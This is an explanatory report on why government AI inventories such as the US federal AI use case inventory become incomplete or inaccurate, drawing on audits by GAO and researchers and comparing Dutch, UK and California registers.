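# Why AI system inventories go out of date and what keeps them accurate

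## What an AI inventory records and the four ways it can be wrong

An AI inventory, or AI register, is a list of the AI systems that a government or organisation uses or plans to use. Each entry covers one system, or one use of a system, and records its purpose, the office that runs it, the data it draws on and its safeguards. Governments often publish these lists. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traces public registers back to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which launched theirs in 2020. The United States now publishes one every year for its federal agencies, and the 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

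Oversight starts with the inventory because nobody can test, question or stop a system without knowing that it exists. Auditors need a list to sample an agency's AI from, and officials need one to order unsafe systems off. The US inventory began as the first step in this kind of oversight. Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), which President Trump signed in December 2020, required agencies to list their AI uses every year and check existing ones against principles that included lawfulness, accuracy and security. Within 120 days of finishing the list, agencies had to produce a plan to fix or retire any use that fell short. If a system was missing from the list, the agency would neither check it nor plan to fix or retire it.

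### The rules and the yearly cycle

Congress turned the duty into law with the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2023. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) runs the inventory and issues the detailed instructions. In 2024, under President Biden, OMB's memorandum M-24-10 required extra safeguards for uses that could significantly affect people's rights or safety, which agencies had to label "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, memorandum M-25-21 merged the two labels into one, "high-impact", which covers uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The yearly inventory continued under both administrations.

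Each inventory entry covers a use case, meaning one purpose for which an agency uses AI, so the number of entries can differ from the number of systems. Das and colleagues point to two Justice Department entries titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", a commercial product that appears twice because two of the department's bureaus use it. *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) searched for unlisted uses while preparing its 2024 file, and also combined similar uses into single entries, which reduces the number of entries.

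OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set out the latest cycle. It starts with a data call, in which each agency asks all its offices to report their AI by a set date. The later steps depend on the offices' answers, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. Agencies had to submit their entries to OMB by December 22, 2025. For twenty routine uses of commercial AI, such as summarising a long report or transcribing a meeting, an agency could certify once that it had them and skip the individual entries, unless a use was high-impact. Defence, intelligence and most basic research fall outside the inventory. Each agency had to post its own file on its website by January 28, 2026. OMB then combined the public files into one, which it released on April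 14.

The original deadline for publication was December 2, but the administration postponed it because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the trade news site FedScoop. The Federal Housing Finance Agency had already posted its file on October 27, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). The Small Business Administration published in March, two months after the new deadline, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The Environmental Protection Agency revised its file as late as May 4, according to the dates on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), three weeks after OMB made its consolidated copy. The "2025 inventory" is therefore a collection of files from different months. OMB encourages agencies to update their public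 files continuously but requires updates only once a year. In this cycle, agencies also had to record how they had met an April 3, 2026 deadline for putting safeguards on high-impact uses.

Even the growth rate depends on which 2024 snapshot is used as the baseline. Government Executive measured a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop reported a rise of nearly 70%, which is consistent with a baseline of the 2,133 entries that Das and colleagues found in OMB's 2024 file.

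### What an entry contains

Every use case is at one of four stages. In pre-deployment, the agency is still developing or buying the AI. A pilot is a limited test. A deployed use is one the agency has authorised or is actively using for its work, and a retired use is one that appeared in the previous year's inventory and has since stopped. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counted 1,818 of the 2025 entries, about half, as deployed or in pilot. FedScoop put the retired share at roughly 9%.

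OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to keep retired uses in the inventory and mark them as no longer in use. Since 2025, an agency has had to list a retired use only once more, in the next inventory. It may then remove the use but may never reuse its identifier. The definition of "retired" covers only uses that the agency reported the year before, so a tool that an office starts using after one data call and stops using before the next fits no stage and never has to be listed.

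Stage and label together decide how much an agency has to disclose. The public file has 36 columns, and nine of them apply only to deployed, high-impact uses. For these the agency must report:

- whether it tested the system before deployment
- whether it completed an impact assessment
- what the potential impacts are and how it identified them
- whether anyone reviewed the system independently
- whether it monitors for adverse effects
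- whether it trains the operators
- whether there is a fail-safe
- whether affected people can appeal
- how it consulted users and the public

Few entries get this far. Das and colleagues' figures imply that about 227 of the 3,611 entries, or 6%, were both deployed and high-impact.

One inventory entry, DHS-2408, is the *Hurricane Score*, a machine-learning model used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). ICE supervises some noncitizens in the community through a programme that is an alternative to detention, and the model estimates how likely each of them is to abscond. ICE built the model in-house, trained it on the records of people no longer in the programme, and has used it since February 2019. An officer or analyst enters information ICE already has about a person, including age and sex, and the model returns a score from 1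 to 5. The officer may then weigh the score with other factors when deciding whether to tighten or loosen supervision.

DHS reported that it had tested the model, assessed its impact, set up monitoring and trained the operators. The department's chief AI officer did the independent review. DHS marked a fail-safe "not applicable" and, when asked about appeals, chose the preset answer that law, operational limitations or governmentwide guidance precludes them. It acknowledged that a wrong score might lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for someone.

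A congressional aide could use this to ask which of those three reasons rules out an appeal, or why this kind of tool doesn't need a fail-safe. The aide would not learn how often the score is wrong or how many people have received one, because OMB doesn't ask for either on its form.

### Four kinds of error

All of this assumes that the entry exists and is accurate. That assumption can fail in four ways, and the consequences for an overseer differ.

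A *missing entry* is a system in use that the inventory should list but does not. One example is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. DHS says ICE has used it since May 20, 2025. DHS disclosed its AI uses that July, but the app was a new addition to the department's next inventory, posted on January 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The news outlet 404 Media had already reported on the app by then. In the new entry, ICE described both the pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment as still in progress. People who relied on the inventory had no reason to ask about either during the eight months that the app was in use but not listed.

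A *ghost entry* describes a system that the agency has retired, that never existed or that is not AI. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed the civilian agencies' inventories and found that some of the listed uses were not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate audit of DHS, found that the department had taken no steps to verify whether its listed uses were AI, and recommended that it start. Entries also become ghosts when a system is retired after the inventory is published. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that DHS marked the Hurricane Score as retired when it updated its own file in July 2026. OMB's April file still lists it as a deployed, high-impact system, though ICE no longer runs it. Ghost entries do less harm than missing ones, but they waste reviewers'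 time and inflate the totals that officials and reporters quote as a measure of adoption.

A *stale field* is an answer that was true when someone wrote it but no longer is. ICE has a tool that translates speech in immigration interviews. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* recorded that DHS's 2024 file listed the tool as in development. The January 2026 file still listed it as in pre-deployment. In the July 2026 update, DHS changed the stage to deployed and gave a start date of June 2025. Agencies have to answer the nine safeguard questions only for deployed uses, so the out-of-date stage excused ICE from all nine while its officers were already using a high-impact tool.

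A *wrong label* is an incorrect classification, especially of whether a use is high-impact. Das and colleagues found two entries in the 2025 inventory for PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs had classified it as high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons had not, although both entries described the same kind of output and both had been labelled rights-impacting the year before. The label applies to the use rather than the software, so two offices could in principle reach different answers in good faith, but it is hard to see why the office that holds the prisoners would have the lower-stakes use. When a high-impact use is labelled as not high-impact, the overseer can still see the system, but the agency no longer has to apply the safeguards or answer questions about them. Wrong labels are also the hardest of the four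 errors to prove, because "principal basis" is a matter of judgement that can't be checked against a log or invoice.

### Completeness, accuracy and filled-in fields

Missing entries make an inventory incomplete, while ghosts, stale fields and wrong labels make it inaccurate. Suppose an agency runs 100 AI systems and publishes 80 entries, one per system. Ten of the entries are ghosts, and ten more have a stale field or a wrong label. The inventory is 70% complete, since it covers 70 of the 100 systems, and 75% accurate, since 60 of its 80 entries are correct. Improving one figure can worsen the other. OMB tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure whether to report a use, which is sensible advice for completeness but will also let in some things that are not AI.

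Accuracy and completeness also need different checks. An auditor can test accuracy by sampling entries from the list and comparing each with the system it describes. Finding systems missing from the list requires evidence from outside it, such as purchase records or, in the case of Mobile Fortify, press reports.

GAO's best-known finding is that 15 of the 20 inventories it assessed in 2023 were incomplete or inaccurate. GAO compared the data agencies had reported with the requirements in federal guidance, and it told the 15 agencies to add required information and make their data match the guidance. The comparison provides strong evidence of bad entries but weak evidence about missing ones, because it could not count what agencies never reported.

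Counting filled-in fields takes less work than either check, but it doesn't establish completeness or accuracy. Among entries that had to report which demographic variables a model uses, Das and colleagues found that blanks fell from 57.6% in 2024 to 34.5% in 2025, but the number of entries that named a variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Many of the new answers were generic assurances, which still count as filled fields. The Justice Department also gave a generic answer when it decided that 32 uses OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact were not, justifying all 32 decisions with the same sentence.

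A blank field in an inventory does not prove that a safeguard is missing. In 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question about potential impacts empty for 94 of its deployed, high-impact AI uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the department might be taking as much care as before and have chosen not to publish the details, but the missing answers gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was taking that care.

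## Which AI systems the US federal inventory has missed, and why

Nobody has a complete list of federal AI systems to compare the inventory with, so auditors have tested it indirectly. Some have counted the agencies that published nothing, others have checked entries against the instructions, and a few have searched the inventory for systems they already knew about. Only the last method can prove that an entry is missing, and only for one system at a time. Auditors have found some serious omissions, including a face-recognition system at the border, but none of the audits gives the total number of missing systems.

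### Audits from 2020 to 2024

The first count of federal AI uses was made before the inventory existed. For *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, four academics looked for AI at the 142 most significant federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies. They found 157 uses at 64 of them, as Das and colleagues note. They counted only machine learning (software that learns from data), which is narrower than the legal definition of AI that agencies now use, so 157 is probably low even for its time. But the census gave later researchers a list of agencies where outsiders had found AI in use.

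Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, used that list to test the first inventories. Agencies should have posted them by March 2022, and the researchers searched for them from late October to mid-November. Neither the executive order nor its guidance made clear which bodies counted as agencies, so the researchers calculated the failure rate for several groups. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that might be subject to the order, 168 (76%) had neither published an inventory nor listed their AI uses in their parent department's inventory. Among the 125 with more than 400 employees, the rate was 62%.

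Some of those bodies may have had no AI, and the order did not clearly require them to say so. The researchers looked separately at 49 bodies where the census had found AI, and 23 of them, or 47%, had published nothing. This is the lowest of their rates but the most informative, because each of the 23 had AI to report a few years earlier. Some of the 23 may not have violated the order, since they could have dropped their AI after the census or had only uses that the order exempted.

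Lawrence and colleagues also found that the DHS inventory omitted the Traveler Verification Service, which matches travellers' faces when they enter or leave the country. Customs and Border Protection, the part of DHS that runs the system, had other uses listed in the inventory. It had also published six privacy impact assessments of its entry and exit checks and built a website about the technology, so secrecy can't explain the omission. The officials who compiled the inventory may never have looked at the privacy filings, or they may have decided that the system fell outside the rules.

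GAO's review of December 2023 dealt mainly with the quality of what agencies did report. It covered 23 large civilian agencies, of which 20 had sent OMB a total of 1,241 uses for fiscal year 2022. Agencies described only 228 of these as in production. The faults that GAO found in 15 of the 20 inventories were of several kinds:

- Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as the life-cycle stage or the office responsible.
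- Nine gave a life-cycle stage that was not among the choices. Veterans Affairs, for example, entered "FDA approved".
- Nine included research projects that the guidance excluded, 277 in all.
- Four listed the same use more than once.
- Two, DHS and the State Department, listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The State Department removed 15.

The agencies gave mostly mundane explanations. Veterans Affairs officials said that none of the stages listed on the form fitted their uses and that there was no "other" option. The US Agency for International Development attributed its research entries to a staff oversight. The State Department had included research projects because it expected them to come into use later.

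Several of these faults made the inventory too long. The 277 research projects alone made up 22% of the total, so an audit that people often cite as evidence of missing AI found hundreds of entries that did not belong. GAO's separate audit of DHS in 2024 found that the department had also listed a cybersecurity tool that was not AI.

Passing the 2023 review was also weak evidence that an inventory was complete. The five agencies that passed had 19 entries in total. The Justice Department passed with four, and by 2025 it was reporting 314. Some of that increase is surely new AI, but if the department had been running 40 systems in 2022 and listing four, GAO would not have caught the omissions by comparing the inventory with the guidance. Three more agencies told GAO that they had no AI. The 2020 census had found some at one of them, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and another,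 the Small Business Administration (SBA), did have some.

All of these findings are out of date, because OMB has since changed the form and the rules, and agencies have replaced the files that the auditors read. The audits published in 2026 cover only one agency each, but they show more clearly how an omission happens.

### The unlisted fraud detectors at the SBA

In 2021 the SBA adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in its COVID-19 loan programmes, but it did not report the tool in 2021, 2022 or 2023. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, officials said they had believed the agency had nothing to report. They had asked about AI only inside the chief information officer's office.

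The SBA missed its AI for three years because officials asked too few offices. It fixed this in 2024 with a central form for finding AI across the agency, and by the end of the year it had an internal list of 21 uses. But it failed to publish the list, so its AI was missed for a fourth year, although its website had promised an inventory by December. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether anyone had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff who had run the inventory no longer worked there.

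In March 2025 the SBA paused all its AI for a management review, and it published its first inventory a year later. The inventory listed seven uses, all with start dates in 2025, so the 2021 fraud tool never appeared in a public inventory. The agency has since discontinued that tool. The seven entries are also doubtful, because officials told GAO that none of these uses involved end users yet, which appears to conflict with the operational dates the SBA had given them.

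In 2026, the inventory was missing a second fraud detector, a pilot for pandemic loans. The inspector general, the SBA's internal watchdog, reported the omission in an advisory released on September 28 (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers said it wasn't, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

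The pilot may be the work of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Bracken mentions a $300,000 contract the SBA signed with Palantir in January 2026 for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", but does not say outright that this is the pilot in the advisory. The SBA signed the contract after the December deadline for sending entries to OMB but before posting its own file in March. If the contract is for the same pilot, the agency could have added it before posting, or afterwards in one of the voluntary updates OMB encourages.

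That same September, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration published a report on AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that the auditors found testing documents for only one of the five uses they discussed. The unit that produces the IRS inventory said it had checked the data behind its models, but it had not prioritized documenting the procedures. The finding concerns the evidence behind listed uses and does not show whether any IRS systems are missing from the inventory.

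### Definitions and the research exemption

Officials who do ask every office still have to decide what counts as AI. Agencies use a definition from a 2019 defence law that covers, among much else, any artificial system "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Lawrence and colleagues argue that such broad wording leaves agencies to do most of the classifying themselves. The resulting inventories in 2022 were uneven. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses, mostly in science, while the border agency left out a facial recognition system.

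The broad definition brings ordinary software into the inventory, while exemptions exclude some systems that are clearly AI. The research exemption has changed the totals most. Under OMB's 2025 instructions, agencies do not list AI that they use to carry out basic or applied research. They must still list it if the research aims to develop an application for the agency's own use, the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or an approved agreement exists to move the AI into operations. A laboratory therefore has to judge a project's purpose, which can change partway through.

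The number of AI uses reported by NASA and the Energy Department, which both do a lot of research, has varied widely. The table compares them with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose count rose more steadily. The 2022 figures are what agencies reported to OMB, including uses they did not make public, while the later figures are public disclosures.

| Agency | Fiscal year 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
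|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 18 | 425 |
| Energy | 117 | about 79 | 340 |
| HHS | 87 | 271 | 447 |

GAO named NASA among the nine agencies that had wrongly included research in 2022. In 2024 NASA disclosed 18 uses, and in 2025 it disclosed 425. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its use of AI had changed in a major way. NASA had added research uses that it previously left out, after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission. If Dooren is right, nearly all of the 407 additional entries describe AI that NASA already had or would have left out under its earlier practice.

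It is not obvious which of NASA's counts was correct. The 2025 rules still exempt most research, and Dooren said most of the agency's AI remains in the research or discovery phases. An auditor who applied the exemption strictly might remove many of the new entries, as GAO would have done in 2023, but one who cared more about public knowledge of government AI would think the 18 entries in 2024 were too few.

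The Energy Department's count has swung as well. When Lawrence and colleagues read its public file in 2022, it listed 45 uses, all from three offices. They thought this implausible because a single Energy office had said in 2020 that it had more than 60 AI projects under way. The count grew in 2023 and fell in 2024. The department attributed the 2023 growth to a clarification of what counted as research and development. In 2025 the count reached 340, which FedScoop describes as a 330% increase on the year before. The 2023 clarification may not explain this latest increase, some of which may well be new AI.

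### National security and withheld entries

The inventory excludes defence and intelligence AI, and civilian agencies don't have to list AI that is part of a national security system. These exempt systems may not be fully listed anywhere else. GAO's 2023 review recalled its March 2022 finding that the Defense Department had no high-level plan for building a comprehensive AI inventory of its own. By November 2023, the department had not fully carried out GAO's recommendations.

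A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular high-impact use. OMB excuses the intelligence agencies from reporting these waivers, but the Defense Department must report them. The public could therefore learn that the department had waived a safeguard for a system it never had to list in an inventory.

Civilian agencies can also send an entry to OMB but withhold it from the public when publication would conflict with the law or government policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. OMB explicitly forbids withholding a use because the public never interacts with it, or in order to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest.

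GAO's 2023 review counted 353 of the 1,241 AI uses that agencies sent to OMB, or 28%, as not public. The State Department had cleared only 10 of its 71 for release. But GAO counted a use as public only if the agency had explicitly said it could be released, so the 353 include uses for which the agency left that question blank. The 353 also include all 117 of the Energy Department's uses, although the department had a public inventory listing 45. The number of uses deliberately withheld was probably a good deal lower.

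Agencies did not always publish the uses they had cleared for release. In its submission to OMB, the Commerce Department marked 266 of its 285 uses as releasable, but Lawrence and colleagues had found only 49 in its main public file in late 2022. The submission may be more recent than that file, which would explain some of the gap. The National Science Foundation stated in its public inventory that it had no uses that met the order's requirements, but it listed six in its submission to OMB.

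An outsider usually can't tell whether an agency withheld an entry or forgot it. According to FedScoop, the Transportation Department was unusual in 2023 in listing uses with their details redacted, so readers at least knew the uses existed. FedScoop later reported that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. Agencies had to keep retired uses in the 2024 file, so retirement alone should not have removed the entry. The department may have withheld it, merged it into another entry or missed it.

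OMB could make this clearer by requiring each agency to publish the number of entries it withholds. When a waiver concerns a withheld use, OMB already requires the agency to include that use in a public total, but the inventory instructions have no such rule for withheld entries in general.

### Bought software and borrowed systems

AI that arrives inside a commercial product is easy to miss. A model that an agency develops has a project and a team that can answer a data call, but an AI feature added in a word processor update may have neither. The rules have also changed. The 2020 order exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, while the 2025 instructions require agencies to inventory AI whether it stands alone or is part of another application, and whether the agency or a third party developed it. The same feature could therefore be exempt from one inventory and reportable in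 a later one, even if neither the software nor its use had changed.

Some of the AI that federal officials use belongs to other organizations. In June 2021 GAO reported that 20 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used face-recognition systems. Most did not track their employees' use of systems owned by state, local or private bodies. GAO recommended that 13 agencies start tracking this, and its later review found that ten had done so by November 2023. GAO was not auditing the AI inventory, but an agency can't report outside face-recognition services there if it doesn't know which ones its investigators use.

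Shared projects create a similar gap inside departments. In 2022 the US Geological Survey supplied 55 of the Interior Department's 65 listed uses. Some appeared to be joint work with other Interior bureaus, such as the Fish and Wildlife Service, that had listed no uses themselves. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that only some government offices had assigned an employee to the inventory. At the Energy Department, each of the three offices that reported any uses named one person as the contact for all of them.

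Brookings notes that the inventories also do not account for AI that agencies use through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that the Trump administration launched in 2025. AI does not qualify for a research or defence exemption just because DOGE brought it in.

### Weak incentives and thin staffing

An agency gains little by completing its inventory. Lawrence and colleagues cite older research on bureaucracies suggesting that agencies neglect duties that nobody enforces and that seem remote from their main work. The timing may have made this worse, since President Trump signed the order in the last weeks of his first term and agencies had reason to wonder whether it would last. The weather and oceans agency may have had more to gain. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that its long list helped it argue for more AI funding, which it received.

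Lawrence and colleagues favor a lack of capacity as the explanation. In their view, agencies had too few people who understood AI and too few leaders who cared about the task, and vague instructions left the available staff with more to decide. The SBA fits this account well. The staff responsible for its 2024 inventory had left by the time GAO asked about it, and in February 2026 the agency was still working out how to fill their roles. The missing border system fits less well, because that agency had staff who could write six privacy assessments. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations, and the two cases probably have different causes.

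Hiring figures support the view that AI expertise is scarce in the federal government. Brookings found that just under 3% of more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Listings that asked for such skills rose to 318 in 2024, but from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026 the government posted only 160 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. At least a quarter of the AI listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired through them may still have been on probation, and easier to dismiss, when the administration cut the workforce in 2025. Brookings could not establish how many had left. Such recruits could tell an office whether its new software counts as AI, even though most would not compile the inventory themselves.

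### Twenty common uses that share one form

The main list now omits the most widely used AI in government by design. An agency can certify 20 commercial uses once, on a separate form, no matter how many of its offices have them. These uses include scheduling meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, generating code, booking travel, running cybersecurity controls and unlocking a phone with one's face.

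OMB argues that AI is now so common in office software that reporting every instance individually is "impracticable". The law still requires agencies to account for these uses, so OMB settled on a yearly certification. There is a good practical case for this, since an agency with 50 offices that each use the same assistant for ten of these tasks could end up with 500 nearly identical entries. Writing them would take time that officials could give to the systems that decide people's benefits, and the extra entries would make those systems harder for readers to find.

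The objection is that an overseer then learns very little about the tools most employees use. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the 2025 commercial file named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. OMB did not ask the agencies what data these tools handled or who oversaw them. In 2024, OMB had asked whether each entry in the main inventory was one of 19 common commercial tasks, so such a task could still have its own entry and description.

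An agency can still write an individual entry for a more specific use of one of these products, which partly answers the objection. Government Executive counted 102 entries in the 2025 inventory for uses that ran on some version of Copilot. A high-impact use also still needs its own entry, even if the task is on the list of 20.

The high-impact rule protects people only if someone in the agency notices that an ordinary tool is being used for serious work. OMB's list includes transcribing or summarising a virtual meeting "or interview". That covers a recorded staff meeting, but it could also cover an interview with a benefits applicant, whose case might depend on something the summary left out. The agency would have to recognise the difference and then decide whether the summary was a principal basis for its decision. Lawrence and colleagues had made a related point about the earlier exemption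 for common commercial products, which was that reliance on ChatGPT could matter a great deal, depending on what an agency used it for. Collective reporting seems sensible for travel bookings and calendar reminders, but it is harder to defend for drafting and summarising, because one office may use a product for trivial work while another uses it for work that affects people's rights.

### Why a rising count is not a measure of rising use

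OMB's consolidated files contain 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Changes in reporting can affect these totals, so the fivefold increase over two years doesn't show that federal use of AI grew fivefold. For fiscal year 2022, agencies had sent OMB 888 uses that they cleared for the public, so the count fell by a fifth in 2023. The government is very unlikely to have cut its use of AI that much in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The drop is much more likely to reflect changes in reporting, since the earlier lists wrongly included hundreds of research projects.

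The two published growth rates for 2025, about 70% and 105%, differ because some agencies filed late the year before. The list that the Biden administration released in December 2024 had about 1,700 uses, but several agencies had missed the deadline, and an updated version of that year's list reached 2,133, FedScoop reported. Government Executive's 105% rate starts from a base of 1,757, close to the first version, so it counts 376 uses that agencies reported for 2024 as growth in 2025. The rate of about 70% is therefore better, but it still measures growth in entries.

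NASA and the Energy Department, whose counts have long depended on how they treat research, account for a large part of the increase from 2024 to 2025. Between the final 2024 list and the 2025 file, the total rose by 1,478, or 69%. NASA contributed 407 of these, or 28% of the increase. The growth rate falls to 51% without NASA in either year, and to about 40% without the Energy Department as well. Nine agencies also reported uses for the first time in 2025, according to Brookings, and a first report may include systems that an agency has run for years.

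The remaining growth is hard to interpret too, because agencies divide their AI into entries in different ways. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the American taxpayers' group NTU, notes that 32 consecutive rows in a GAO spreadsheet of AI uses are all chatbots for taxpayers. Another agency might have listed them as one chatbot service. The total also includes planned and retired uses, so it can rise when an agency proposes a use and stay up for a year after the agency switches one off.

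Other changes lower the count. Agencies now report some of the most common uses on a separate commercial form, so the 2025 total of 3,611 excludes them. On that form, 86.7% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports, compared with 39.0% in 2024. Das and colleagues, who report these figures, expect that the increase partly reflects real adoption and partly the convenience of answering once for the whole agency. The inventory's total could therefore be growing faster than federal AI use in one part of government and more slowly in another.

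Counting only one kind of AI doesn't help if the count comes from the same inventories. GAO reported that selected agencies increased their use of generative AI, which produces text or images, about ninefold from 2023 to 2024. A GAO review of generative AI at 12 agencies relied on the inventories of 11 of them, so any change in what those agencies chose to list would also affect its counts.

Even so, federal use of AI is almost certainly rising. The number of employees with access to it is better evidence than the number of inventory entries, because it doesn't depend on how an agency divides its AI into entries or what it counts as research. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, told a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the government's largest agencies had each deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, FedScoop reported.

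## What registers elsewhere show, and how missing systems can be estimated

The Netherlands has come closer than the United States to counting its government's AI independently of its register. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI they were using or had used. They reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the public Algorithm Register (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024).

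### The Dutch register

The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was. The court's full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), shows that 120 of the 433 systems were in use, 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had ended, and five had an unknown status. The court found 22 of the 433 in the register. Even if all 22 were in use, the register would have covered only 18% of the systems in use.

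Many of the 433 systems didn't have to be in the register. Dutch policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to publish their "impactful" AI systems, and the court did its count more than a year before that deadline. When a member of parliament asked why only 5% were registered, the government answered that not all AI systems have to be (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

A fairer measure would count only the systems that belong in the register, but the result would depend on how organisations classify their own AI. Organisations rated 30 of the 287 systems in use or under trial as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and gave no rating for another 42. The court warned that they have an incentive to choose a lower rating, because the strict requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Three organisations that had AI for comparing fingerprints each gave it a different rating, from minimal to limited to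 high risk, though this could be justified if they use it for different purposes. If an organisation downgraded a system it had not registered, the register's coverage would appear to improve.

The count of 433 systems also came from a data call, and it has the same weaknesses as data calls in the United States. The court followed up on blank fields, but it did not check whether the lists were correct or complete. It left out military and national security systems, and officials' use of tools such as ChatGPT on personal accounts. Organisations had bought 29% of the systems in use or under trial, and one told the court that it could now realistically acquire AI without knowing it. The survey could not count AI that organisations did not know they had, so the true number may well have been higher than 433.

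In 2026, the central government's internal audit service examined 37 of the register's entries, from ten organisations, as reported in Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). Administrative fields were nearly always in order, but the impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries. In the field for weighing a system's pros and cons, organisations listed almost only pros. Outsiders could not understand a third of the entries at all.

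The auditors started from existing entries, but they also found a likely source of missing ones. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they bought, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was also unclear whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it, so each could leave the job to the other.

At least one omission has a different cause. The Dutch benefits agency still uses an unregistered algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance"), according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which carried a news agency's summary of a report in de Volkskrant. Since 2022 the agency has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the agency had found most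 of them through the algorithm. The Court of Audit criticised the scheme in May 2025, partly because staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Both the agency and its auditor therefore knew about the algorithm, but 19 months later it was still not in the register.

### Britain's transparency records

In November 2021 the UK government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools in a public repository. In March 2024 the government began phasing in a requirement for central departments to use it. By May 2025 the repository had 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Only about six records therefore date from the first two and a half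 years.

The repository then grew faster. It had 125 records in early 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, counted 133 that summer.

The government also met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. But departments drew up the list themselves, so the target did not cover tools they had missed. It also excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and tools that departments adopted after March.

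The repository covers a tool only if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or deals with the public directly, so an assistant that officials use only for internal paperwork can be left out. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, and the minister, Murray, pointed to the repository's records (*Government Departments*, 2026). They can help someone find out which algorithms might affect a citizen, but they were never meant to list all of the government's AI.

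According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the government analysed the published records in March 2026 to evaluate how well they improved public understanding and trust.

### California's count rose from none to six

A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed instructions to 204 agencies and sent weekly reminders. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) recorded answers from 198 of them (97%), and none reported a high-risk system.

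The news organisation CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the state used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. The prisons and unemployment benefits agencies were both among the 198 that had answered, so the high response rate showed only that agencies had returned the form.

In June 2026 the second edition listed six high-risk systems in use. The corrections department uses three of them to plan rehabilitation, predict reoffending and recommend penalties for parole violations. California State University uses one to supervise remote exams and another to detect AI-written coursework. The sixth looks for fraud in unemployment claims. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), some had been in use for years, including COMPAS, which the corrections department had used for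 at least a decade.

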